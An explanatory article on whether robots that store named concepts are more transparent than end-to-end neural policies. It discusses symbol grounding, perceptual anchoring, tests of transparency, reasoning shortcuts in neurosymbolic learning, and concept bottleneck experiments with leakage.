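# Do explicit concept representations make robot perception more transparent than end-to-end neural networks?

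## What it means to make a robot's perception explicit and transparent

Robot perception turns sensor readings, such as camera images, into information the robot can act on. Engineers build it in two broad ways. Some robots store named facts about their surroundings, including which objects are present, what properties they have, and how they relate to one another. Others use a single trained neural network to turn sensor data into motor commands, and nobody names the values it computes in between. Many researchers expect the first kind of robot to be more transparent, meaning that people can find out how the robot interpreted the scene and why it moved as it did. Others expect that relying on named facts will make perception less accurate or leave out much of what a robot needs.

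In this debate, a concept is a property, object type or relation that people have a name for, such as "red", "cup" or "inside". A robot has an explicit concept representation if its stored state consists of named concepts with values that a person can read and change. An end-to-end policy is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor input into actions, with no requirement that it use named concepts in between.

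### A cup near the edge of a table

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a spoon from a table. A cup stands beside the spoon, a few centimetres from the table's edge. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

In the explicit design, an object detector marks regions of the camera image and attaches a label to each. Other routines estimate distances and compare positions. Together they write a short list of records:

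- on(cup_1, table_1), confidence 0.94
- near_edge(cup_1, table_1), confidence 0.81
- beside(spoon_1, cup_1), confidence 0.90

A planner, a program that searches for actions that lead to a goal, takes this list as its only input. One of its rules is that if near_edge has a confidence above 0.7, the arm must push the object inward before reaching past it. The cup's near_edge confidence is 0.81, so the arm moves the cup ten centimetres toward the middle and then takes the spoon. A person who thinks the cup is already safe can set near_edge to false, and the arm will go straight for the spoon.

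The end-to-end design passes the same image through many layers of arithmetic to produce a vector of, say, 1,024 numbers. The last layers convert that vector into seven numbers for the arm: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing. The arm may push the cup inward here too, if the human demonstrations in its training data did so. But nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in the vector, such as the −0.37 in position 412. The cup's distance from the edge is probably in the vector somewhere, but spread over many numbers, so there is no line where a person could look it up or correct it.

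Sridharan, Mota and Leonardis, in *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, describe a Baxter, an industrial robot with arms, that rearranges cubes on a table and represents relations such as "below" explicitly in a logic program. When a person asked why it had picked up the blue cube first, the robot replied that it had to pick up the red cube, which was below the blue one. When asked why it believed the red cube was below the blue one, it replied that it had observed this at step zero. The program can trace a belief back to an observation, but it can't explain how image processing produced that observation. If a cube had been mislabelled, the robot would have given an equally fluent answer.

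### The designs in between

Most real systems lie between the two versions of the cup robot. Write x for the image, c for a set of named concepts and a for the action. An end-to-end policy computes a = π(x), where π is a trained network. A slightly more structured network first divides the image into slots, which are vectors that each represent one object, usually without a name. The cup then has its own vector, but nothing labels it as a cup. In a more structured design, the robot predicts named concepts and a trained controller picks the action from them, so that a = π(c). A concept bottleneck model has this shape, since it computes its answer only from the named concepts it predicts. In the most structured designs, hand-written rules replace the trained controller. Mixed designs, a = π(c, x), give the controller both the named concepts and the image, and they matter a good deal for transparency.

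Self-driving car researchers tried several designs between fully explicit and end-to-end systems early on. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), some of their systems predict a few quantities that bear directly on driving and pass them to a hard-coded controller. If the car makes a questionable manoeuvre, an engineer can check which quantity was wrong. In other systems, one network labels every region of an image before a trained driving network receives it, so engineers can study labelling errors separately from driving errors.

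Even a robot that relies mainly on explicit rules usually has neural networks underneath, because it has to turn pixels into concepts such as "cup". *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places systems on a line from formal symbols to high-dimensional vectors and finds that most of them mix the two. Its example is SayCan, in which a language model picks from a fixed list of named skills. People can read the list, but a neural network computes how likely each skill is to succeed. So calling a robot "explicit" describes one of its layers, and it helps to specify which.

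The vocabulary can also come from different sources. Garg, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Semantics for Robotic Mapping, Perception and Interaction*, distinguish meaning that people provide beforehand from meaning that the robot learns by watching or handling things. They observed that most mobile robots and drones in use at the time made little use of either and worked from geometric maps. On such a map, the cup is an obstacle of a certain height. One way to add names is to use a scene graph, a map whose nodes are objects or places and whose edges are the relations between them.

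### Tying a name to a thing

The planner in the cup example would run exactly as before if a programmer replaced "cup_1" with "g47" everywhere. The program doesn't use the meaning of the word "cup", which only informs people who read the list. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, defined a symbol system as a set of tokens that rules combine purely by their shape, and asked how such tokens could mean anything except to an outside reader. He compared the situation to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more entries. Such a system lacks grounding, which is the link between a symbol in the machine and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for.

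Harnad proposed a hybrid remedy. Learned feature detectors would pick out what is constant in the sensory traces of, say, horses, and the name "horse" would attach to the detector's output. Larger descriptions would then combine names grounded in this way. A robot that builds explicit concepts on top of neural detectors follows much the same plan. In Harnad's account, a detector needs only the features that separate members of a category from the things they could be confused with, so grounding depends on what those alternatives are. A cup detector that has only ever had to tell cups from plates may respond to anything tall and round, including a vase.

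It is hard to tell from outside whether a label describes what a network responds to. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses units inside image classifiers that researchers have labelled with words like "airplane" because the units respond to the parts of pictures that show airplanes. Räz points out that the network may instead be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, a description that fits the same parts of the picture. Räz is writing about features that emerge in training without labels, but the same problem applies to a detector trained to output "cup", since labelled examples also fit several meanings.

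Robots face a further difficulty because objects move, drop out of view and come back. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) gave the name anchoring to creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data that come from the same physical object. Its three functions are finding the object that fits a description, tracking it while it is in view and reacquiring it after it has been out of view. Anchoring differs from grounding a general word such as "blue" because it concerns a symbol for one particular object, such as "cup-22".

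Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe what the robot has to store. At each time t, an anchor α(t) holds a symbol, a percept (the measurements that the robot attributes to one object) and a signature (the current best estimate of the object's properties). A separate relation g connects words to measurements, so that "green" corresponds to certain values of colour. Their example is a robot that patrols a corridor with a camera and an electronic nose and inspects garbage cans. One of its records has the name GAR-36, the description "garbage can, green, smell of ethanol", a pair of coordinates, the corridor's name and a "life" value of 0.8. When the robot fails to see an object where it expects one, the life value falls, and at zero the program deletes the anchor. Another record, GAR-34, contains a percept numbered GAR-35, because the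 scheme is designed to keep an object's name the same when its camera data change.

The scheme can also go wrong here without any visible sign. If someone swaps two identical white cups while the camera faces the other way, every property in the record for cup_1 remains true, but the record is now about the other cup. This matters if only one of them holds hot tea.

### Five tests of transparency

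People often mean different things when they call a model transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether engineers can prove that it converges on a unique solution. Lipton distinguished all three from post-hoc explanations, which give people useful information about a decision without showing the mechanism. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the same three levels.

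Neither design for the cup robot is transparent in all of these senses. The list of three records is decomposable, and if only one rule is applied to it, a person can simulate the last step. A list of 4,000 relations for a cluttered kitchen, with 300 rules, is still decomposable, but it is too large for anyone to simulate. Lipton argued more generally that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The detectors that produce the records are neither simulatable nor decomposable, and since both designs train deep networks, neither has much algorithmic transparency.

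Lipton also asked anyone who claims interpretability to define it first. For robot perception, five tests cover most of what people want from interpretability.

| Test | On the cup scene |
|---|---|
| Readability | Open the stored state. Can a person tell that the robot has the cup down as near the edge? |
| Correct grounding | Slide the cup to the middle of the table. Does near_edge turn false? Does it stay put when only the lighting changes? |
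| Faithful use | Blank out near_edge and leave the image alone. Does the arm behave any differently? |
| Editability | Set near_edge to false by hand. Does the arm go straight for the spoon, as a reader of the word would expect? |
| Auditability | The cup has fallen. Can an outsider with the log establish what the robot had recorded and what it did about it? |

A robot can pass some of these and fail others. Suppose that in every training picture of a cup near an edge, a strip of floor was visible beside the cup. The detector may then output near_edge whenever it picks up floor. The record is perfectly readable and the grounding is wrong. (Theorists call a wrong assignment of meanings that still gives right answers on the training data a reasoning shortcut.)

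The record may also be accurate but have no effect on what the robot does. In the mixed design, where the controller receives the image along with the concepts, training may lead it to rely on the image alone. An engineer who saw near_edge light up on the screen just before the arm pushed the cup inward would naturally connect the two. Lipton describes a more extreme case, a game-playing system in which one model chose the actions and a second model learned to produce the kind of explanation that human players had given. Those explanations could be plausible yet have no bearing on how the first model chose its actions.

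Faithful use does not guarantee editability either. A trained controller may depend on the exact confidence value, gripping harder at 0.93 than at 0.81 because higher values happened to go with heavier cups in training. The action then depends on the record, but a person who corrects the value to 1.0 unintentionally changes the grip. Conversely, overwriting the cup's slot vector with one from another scene might redirect the arm quite predictably, even though no part of the vector is labelled with a word.

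Auditability depends on record-keeping as much as on names. The corridor robot deletes an anchor when its life value runs out, and after that its search function can no longer retrieve the object's properties. An investigator who arrived later could read those properties only if the robot had logged each state.

### Two opposed expectations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for building models that people can read from the start. Rudin argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot match it everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which. Rudin also criticises heat maps that highlight the parts of an image a classifier relies on, because the maps for "Siberian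 husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same on the same photograph. For the cup robot, this argument favours making the arm act directly on near_edge over adding a caption generator to an end-to-end policy.

Rudin also called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates to COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from people reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again.

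This is good evidence for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age, and Rudin limits the strongest claims to such data. A robot has to compute near_edge from pixels first, and the network that does this is the kind of model Rudin would rather avoid. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, that interpretability is much harder to define there, and that readable models take expertise and computing effort to build. But Rudin maintains that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy, even for images. *No silver bullet* raises a different objection, that an explanation read directly from a decision tree can be correct but include conditions that made no difference. A path through the tree might mention the cup's colour, handle and height when its distance from the edge alone determined the answer. For trees and rule lists,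 a program can fix this by efficiently computing the shorter explanation.

The opposite expectation is older. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, reported on mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices with no central model of the office. Each robot consisted of parallel, largely independent activities that connected perception directly to action. Brooks challenged the assumption that a robot needs an objective model with "individuated entities, tracked and identified over time" (quoted in a later retrospective, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*). The record cup_1 is such an entity. Brooks also remarked that critics often took the original paper to advocate no representation at all, which is a broader claim than rejecting tracked individuals.

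Later researchers reached a similar position through machine learning. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) asked whether training perception and control together makes a robot perform better than training them separately. Their network of 92,000 parameters mapped camera images directly to motor torques, and they tested it on tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) described a network that learned to follow roads from less than a hundred hours of driving. Its only training signal was the human driver's steering, but it learned to detect the outline of the road even though nobody had labelled road outlines.

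This work is based on the idea that people choose names for their own purposes. Describing a cup as "near the edge" leaves out which way the handle points, how full the cup is and whether the tablecloth under it will slide, any of which might decide how the arm should move. The weak point of hand-chosen symbols is therefore coverage, meaning how much of what matters in the scene the concept vocabulary can express. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) reports that an earlier driving system that worked through named quantities, such as lane curvature and the distance to the car ahead, lost 40% or more of its control accuracy. This second-hand report shows that the system's handful of concepts was too small for the job, but it doesn't show how well a larger vocabulary would have worked.

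Advocates of end-to-end training mostly concede the transparency problem. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes conventional systems for relying on human-defined features such as lane markings, but acknowledges that errors are difficult to trace to their source without intermediate outputs. Networks can now encode more information about named things than they could when Brooks was writing. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, describes vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are end-to-end policies built on a model already trained on images and text from across the web. Such a policy can follow the plain English instruction "move the cup away from the edge" without storing a record that a person could check to see what it identified as the cup.

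## Theory: when a named concept can mean something else

The record near_edge(cup_1, table_1) is useful only if the detector behind it responds to cups near edges. Engineers can try to ensure this by training the detector on images that people have labelled for that concept, which takes a lot of work. Alternatively, they can train the whole system on its final decisions and hope that the rules connecting concepts to decisions will force each concept to take its intended meaning. This takes less work, and theorists have worked out when it succeeds. It can fail even when the rules are correct and the training data are unlimited.

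### Concepts from a network, decisions from rules

The theory concerns neurosymbolic predictors, models in which a network extracts concepts and logical rules derive the answer from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe such a model in terms of an input x (say, a dashcam image), a vector c of concepts, a label y and a body of rules K. A neural network called the concept extractor computes p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts given the image. A second stage computes p(y | c; K), the probability of each label given the concepts and the rules. Together they give

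p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x).

In words, the model adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations from which the rules derive that label.

Suppose a car uses two concepts, pedestrian and red light, and one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. For one image, the extractor gives red light a probability of 0.9 and pedestrian 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The car goes only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. If the correct action was to stop, training adjusts the network to move that probability closer to 1. The training data usually label only the correct action for each image, because labelling every concept as well is expensive.

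Exchanging the two numbers, so that pedestrian gets 0.9 and red light gets 0.2, leaves the probability of stopping at 0.92. Training rewards both versions equally, although at most one of them describes the road correctly.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this observation by defining a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution p(c | x) that gives the training labels the highest probability any model could, but differs from the true concept distribution. More data or longer training can often correct an ordinary mistake, but a reasoning shortcut already fully satisfies the training objective, so training has nothing left to correct.

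### Counting the meanings that fit

The 2023 paper uses a self-driving car to illustrate the problem and gives a formula for the number of solutions. With only two concepts, there are few enough solutions to count by hand.

Write each scene as a pair (pedestrian, red light). There are four kinds of scene: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The rule gives "go" for (0,0) and "stop" for the rest. Suppose the trained extractor always turns a given kind of scene into the same reported pair. This mapping fits the training data if the reported pair always leads to the same action as the true pair. If all four kinds of scene occur in training, the options are:

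- (0,0) has to come out as (0,0), the only pair that gives "go": 1 option.
- (0,1) can come out as any of the three "stop" pairs: 3 options.
- (1,0) can also come out as any "stop" pair: 3 options.
- (1,1) can too: 3 options.

That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that label every scene correctly. One also identifies the concepts correctly in every scene, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts. Another maps every stop scene to (0,1), so the "red light" concept is active for pedestrians too and the "pedestrian" concept is never active.

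If pedestrians and red lights never occur together in training, the last line drops out, and 3 × 3 = 9 mappings fit the remaining scenes. These mappings leave the output for (1,1) unspecified. The network could report any of four concept pairs there, so there are 9 × 4 = 36 complete mappings. In a quarter of them, the car would drive on when it met a pedestrian and a red light at once.

A second task helps. Suppose the car also has to learn that, in an emergency, it should stop only for pedestrians. Assume that it receives a reliable emergency signal and that training covers every kind of scene both with and without the signal.

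- (0,0) means "go" in both cases, so it has to come out as (0,0): 1 option.
- (0,1) means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, which only (0,1) produces: 1 option.
- (1,0) means "stop" in both cases, so it can come out as (1,0) or (1,1): 2 options.
- (1,1) has the same 2 options.

Now 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 mappings fit, and "pedestrian" is correct in all of them. "Red light" can still be wrong in scenes with a pedestrian, because no action depends on it there.

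The last variant goes back to the single rule but computes each concept only from its own true factor. The pedestrian output depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the light output only on whether there is a red light. An empty road with no red light has to give "go", so both outputs must be 0 when their own factor is absent. A scene with just a pedestrian has to give "stop", and the light output is still 0 there, so the pedestrian output must be 1. The same reasoning fixes the light output, so exactly 1 mapping fits, even without scenes that contain both. But someone first has to separate the pedestrian from the traffic light in the image and identify each one, which is a large part of the grounding problem.

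These counts show how many ways a network could go wrong, but not how often networks do. To measure that, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of neurosymbolic predictor on two small tasks, finding the parity of three bits and adding two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination. For each type, they collected 30 models that fit the data almost perfectly. All the models had learned a shortcut on the parity task, and 83% to 100% had learned one on the addition task. No model learned a shortcut when the network processed each bit or digit separately. Far more errors are possible in real driving. The formula gives a count with more than 900 digits for the rules of BDD-OIA, a benchmark of street scenes with 21 concepts and four actions.

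### A correct stop with a false reason

Suppose a car has learned the shortcut in which its "red light" concept also activates for pedestrians. A child steps into the road and the car stops. Its explanation is "I stopped for a red light". Stopping was right, and it follows validly from the rule that the car must stop at red lights, but the explanation is false because there was no red light.

This car passes some of the five transparency tests. People can read its state, and its decision depends on the stored value of "red light". It fails the test of correct grounding, which makes editing dangerous. An engineer who sees that there is no red light and sets the value to false would send the car toward the child. Rudin's advice to let decisions depend directly on readable concepts would not prevent this, because the car already follows it.

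The error also spreads when engineers reuse the concepts. In the ambulance example from the 2023 paper, engineers take the trained extractor and add a rule that the vehicle may pass red lights in an emergency. Although the car never made a wrong decision in training, the ambulance would drive on when pedestrians were in the road.

Formal verification, the use of automated reasoning to prove that a system always has some property, has the same problem. Engineers might want to prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true. A program translates the network and the property into logic and searches for a counterexample. If the extractor reports every stop scene as (0,1), "pedestrian" is never true, so the program finds no counterexample. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the car stops for people in the road. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues adds that the definitions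 of the concepts may come from a network trained by a third party, so the people doing the proof may not know how that network learned them.

Models can satisfy rules in even more trivial ways when the rules provide most of the training signal. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy the rule "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false. A household robot trained to respect "if an object is fragile, grip it gently" could satisfy the rule by never classifying anything as fragile.

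Reasoning shortcuts don't reduce accuracy on the original task, and the model's answers still follow the rules as applied to its own concepts. The shortcuts may not matter to someone who only wants accurate, rule-abiding answers under familiar conditions, but they do matter to people who want to interpret the concepts or use them for something else.

### What theorists have proved

Concepts are identifiable if every model that fits the labels perfectly must also have the true concepts. Even with correct rules and infinite data, they are not identifiable from labels alone if the rules derive the same label from several concept combinations and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping. Yang and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, an extractor can have no label error and an arbitrarily large concept error, a result the 2026 overview restates.

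The hand count above covered only mappings that always report one definite pair, but real networks output probabilities and can spread them over several pairs. For models that use probabilistic logic, any mixture of two mappings that fit also fits, so a single shortcut implies infinitely many others. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if there are no definite shortcuts, every perfectly fitting model has the true concepts, provided that spreading probability over pairs with different labels never increases the model's confidence in its answer. Common probabilistic methods meet this condition.

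Wang and colleagues found a condition under which a low label error guarantees a low concept error, for inputs made of k parts of the same kind, such as two handwritten digits, when one network reads each part by itself. The condition is that when all the parts have the same value, the rules give a different label for each value. The concept error then shrinks along with the label error, at worst in proportion to the k-th root of the label error. Addition meets this condition, since 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums. The question "are these two bits different?" does not, since 0,0 and 1,1 both give "no", and a network can swap 0 and 1 without changing any label. The guarantee needs much more data as the permitted concept error gets smaller. Halving that error takes roughly four times as many examples with two parts, and roughly sixteen times as many with four.

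Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied how engineers can check their rules before training a system in which each network output should stand for exactly one concept. One check is whether every swap of two concepts breaks a rule. Rules with only one solution always pass this check, but so do some with several. In their counterexample, three outputs should have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each value to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Every swap breaks a rule, but (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) satisfy them all. They also proved that deciding whether any alternative exists is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every set of rules. Their program searches exhaustively, and they tested it in eight small domains.

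Much of this theory assumes that an image determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine the label. The first assumption fails when, for example, a figure is blurred at dusk. The negative results also assume a network that can learn any mapping, while real networks learn some mappings much more easily than others. This difference may make them more likely to learn the true concepts, since pedestrians and traffic lights look different, but nobody has shown that engineers can rely on it.

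### Remedies and their costs

Every remedy but the last removes some of the 27 mappings in the driving example. The last leaves them in place and is meant to expose them.

| Remedy | Mappings left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels for one, two or all three kinds of stop scene | 9, 3 or 1 | People have to annotate concepts, in the worst case for every combination |
| A second task (the emergency rule) | 4 | Labels for the extra task, and finding a task that separates the right concepts |
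| Separate extractors | 1 | A reliable way to isolate each object in the image |
| Reconstruction of the input from the concepts | 6 | An extra network, which is hard to train on street scenes |
| An ensemble that shows uncertainty | 27 | Training several extractors, and handling the cases they flag |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. Marconato and colleagues scored actions and concepts on BDD-OIA with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. Their model scored 71.4 out of 100 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts when trained on actions alone. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. An extractor trained only on concept labels scored 60.3 on concepts, which suggests that most of the remaining error comes from perception and poor annotations. The paper reports poor annotations for left turns.

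A few well-chosen labels can remove much of the ambiguity. In one of Takemura and colleagues' examples, the rules allow eight assignments of four digits. Learning the true value of one output eliminates six of them, and a second label leaves only the correct one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit as an anchor to choose between assignments. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) applies a similar method to BDD-OIA and reports significantly better concepts. Anchoring works if the network places images of the same concept close together internally, which is easier for digits than for a concept such as "obstacle". The 2026 overview lists BDD-OIA as a case where neither full concept labels nor such anchors have eliminated every shortcut.

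**Training on several tasks** gave the highest concept scores in a small arithmetic experiment. Models that learned only to add digits scored about zero, those that learned only to multiply them scored between 38 and 78, depending on the method, and those that learned both scored above 98. The choice of tasks matters, though. Training a model to predict which of two digits is larger, in addition to their sum, can rule out one shortcut and leave another.

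**Separate extractors** eliminated the shortcuts in the experiments with complete data, but not in those with incomplete data. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and never paired an even digit with an odd one. Even with separate extraction, 49 assignments of digits fit the sums. The three types of model scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits. In theory, labels for just the digits 4 and 9 leave only the true assignment, but adding them raised the digit score to 21.5 for one type of model and left the other two below 1. Training evidently can fail to find the best solution even when there is only one.

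**Reconstruction** requires the model to redraw the input from its concepts plus some information about style. A network that reports every stop scene as a red light can't do this, because its concepts no longer show whether the scene contained a pedestrian. A network that swaps the two concepts can still redraw the input by learning the reverse swap. On the 16-pair task, reconstruction alone did not improve the digit scores. Adding the labels for 4 and 9 and a penalty that encouraged the models to use all the digits brought two types of model above 96, but the third reached only 47.

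Renaming the concepts after training is easy, but of the 26 shortcuts in the driving example, it could repair only the plain swap. In the others, the network has lost or scrambled a distinction that renaming can't restore.

With **ensembles**, some shortcuts remain, but the system is less confident about the concepts they affect. The bears method, described in the 2026 overview, trains several extractors to find different solutions and averages their outputs. If one extractor outputs a pedestrian where another outputs a red light, the average is uncertain about both. The extractors agree on concepts that the rules fully determine, so the average stays confident there. Five to ten extractors are enough in practice, and engineers can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label next.

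A single extractor that treats concepts as independent can't represent this kind of doubt. If it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, it would also give a probability of 0.25 to neither being present, and the probability of stopping would fall to 0.75. Training penalizes that, so the extractor tends to assign a high probability to one reading. The overview reports that ordinary neurosymbolic predictors are very confident about poorly grounded concepts.

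### Robots with separately trained detectors

The main argument does not apply to many robots, because their engineers first train the detector on pictures that people have labelled "cup" or "table", and connect it to a planner later. Swapping "cup" and "table" would then produce errors on the detector's training data. The overview's survey of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, supports this point. In one simple game where an agent collects shapes, Badreddine and Spranger used shape detectors trained in advance, and reasoning shortcuts did not arise.

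The same problem arises when an agent has to learn its concepts from rewards. Umili and colleagues studied a simulated agent that must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes to a door. The agent can swap the names "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing any reward, but the swap can do harm on a new task that needs only the gem. They found extremely large numbers of such shortcuts in the task descriptions commonly used for these agents.

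Pretrained vision also does not guarantee good concepts. The BDD-OIA model got its image features from a detector already trained to find objects in road scenes. Its concepts were still poor, because the layers that turned those features into 21 named values learned only from the actions. The same could happen to a robot with a good cup detector if its engineers add a concept such as "safe to push" and train it only on whether the task succeeded.

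Even a separately trained detector can respond to the wrong thing, such as the floor next to the cup. But this is the ordinary problem of misleading training examples, which better examples can fix.

Designs in which the controller is trained too, a = π(c), are more exposed. The network can change the meaning of a concept and learn a different rule to match. For instance, "pedestrian" could come to mean "no pedestrian" while the controller learned to stop when the value was 0. Bortolotti and colleagues call such combinations joint reasoning shortcuts and found that they can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate here without ensuring that the controller learns the right rule. (Leakage, where a concept's numerical value carries extra information, is a further problem for these designs.)

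### Pretrained and foundation models

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider it plausible that foundation models, which learn from vast collections of images and text, could supply well-grounded concepts without new annotation. To match a huge number of pictures with their captions, a model probably has to distinguish red from round and cups from plates, so its training resembles learning from concept labels and many tasks at once.

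The overview cites two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, in which vision-language models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Engineers who use such a model to label training data will pass its mistakes on to the robot's detector.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues for building neurosymbolic systems on foundation models, but it also reports a failure that closely resembles a reasoning shortcut. When prompted to produce both the concepts and a program for solving a task, language models sometimes invented poorly grounded symbols and still reached high accuracy. The cause was different because there were no fixed rules with several solutions. It is still an open question whether foundation models also learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the existing theorems apply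 to models with a separate concept extractor and rule stage.

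## Benchmark experiments on concept bottleneck models

Reasoning shortcuts mostly arise when the concepts have no labels. Concept bottleneck models usually learn from concept labels, which largely fix what each concept means, but two problems remain. Basing every decision on a short list of named concepts may reduce accuracy, and the numbers predicted for those concepts may carry information unrelated to their names. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in image classification, where the output is a bird species or a medical grade. The results are still relevant to robots, because a robot that acts only on predicted concepts has the same structure.

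### From image to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer in two steps, y = f(g(x)). A network g turns the image x into one number per concept, and a predictor f, often just a weighted sum, computes the answer y using only those numbers. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain that the design assumes the image contains no further information about the answer once the concepts are known. In other words, it assumes that the concept list has full coverage.

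Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept values that people supplied, and g separately learns to predict those values. The two parts meet only when the finished model runs.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes.
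- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing L_y + λL_c, where L_y is the error in the answer, L_c is the error in the concepts and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero, this is ordinary end-to-end training.

Concept values can be soft or hard. A soft value is a probability, such as 0.83, or the raw score it is computed from. A hard value is a yes or no, which engineers usually get by rounding the probability.

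To intervene, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one, and f recomputes the answer without retraining. When f works on raw scores, no particular score means "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". An intervention curve plots accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. It should rise if f uses the concepts as their names suggest.

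### The results of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a four-step scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. The typical error was 0.418 grades with joint or sequential training and 0.435 with independent training, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the sequential and independent models about 24%. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the individual attributes wrong, but that is still three or four of the 112 attributes for each bird.

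The interventions were simulations in which a program looked up the true concept values. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models started slightly worse but did best once all ten concepts were correct. One jointly trained model with a very small λ became slightly less accurate when it received the true concepts.

In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, and the models are less likely to confuse it with any one background.

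The way the birds were labelled makes these results better than they would be in a kitchen. Individual annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". Each species therefore has a fixed profile, which makes the concept list complete by construction. A photograph can also have a wing-colour label when the wing is out of view, and g can then get the label right only by recognizing the species from other features. The team corrected only visible attributes in its interventions but still called the results optimistic. Many later studies, including several from 2026, use the same labels.

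### Extra information in the numbers

Suppose a model has to sort pictures of cups into empty and full, with equal numbers of each. Its only concept is "cup", which is present in every picture. After training, g outputs 0.6 for empty cups and 0.9 for full ones, and f predicts "full" whenever the value is above 0.75, so the model classifies every picture correctly.

Someone who reads the value 0.6 would think the model is unsure whether the object is a cup. They can see that it is one, so they correct the value to 1.0, and they do the same for the full cups. These corrections are true, but they give every picture the same value, which erases the only information that separated the two classes. As a result, f answers "full" every time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

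This is leakage because the answer depends only on a part of the stored value that has nothing to do with cups, even though the word "cup" is readable and correctly applied. The model fails the editability test because a correct edit makes its answers worse.

According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers demonstrated leakage first in joint training and then in sequential training, both with soft values. In both types of training, f learns from g's outputs, so it can pick up a regularity in them, such as 0.6 versus 0.9. Independent training trains f only on true values, so f cannot learn such a regularity. The joint-training demonstration, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), also used heat maps to show that g can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image that have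 little to do with it.

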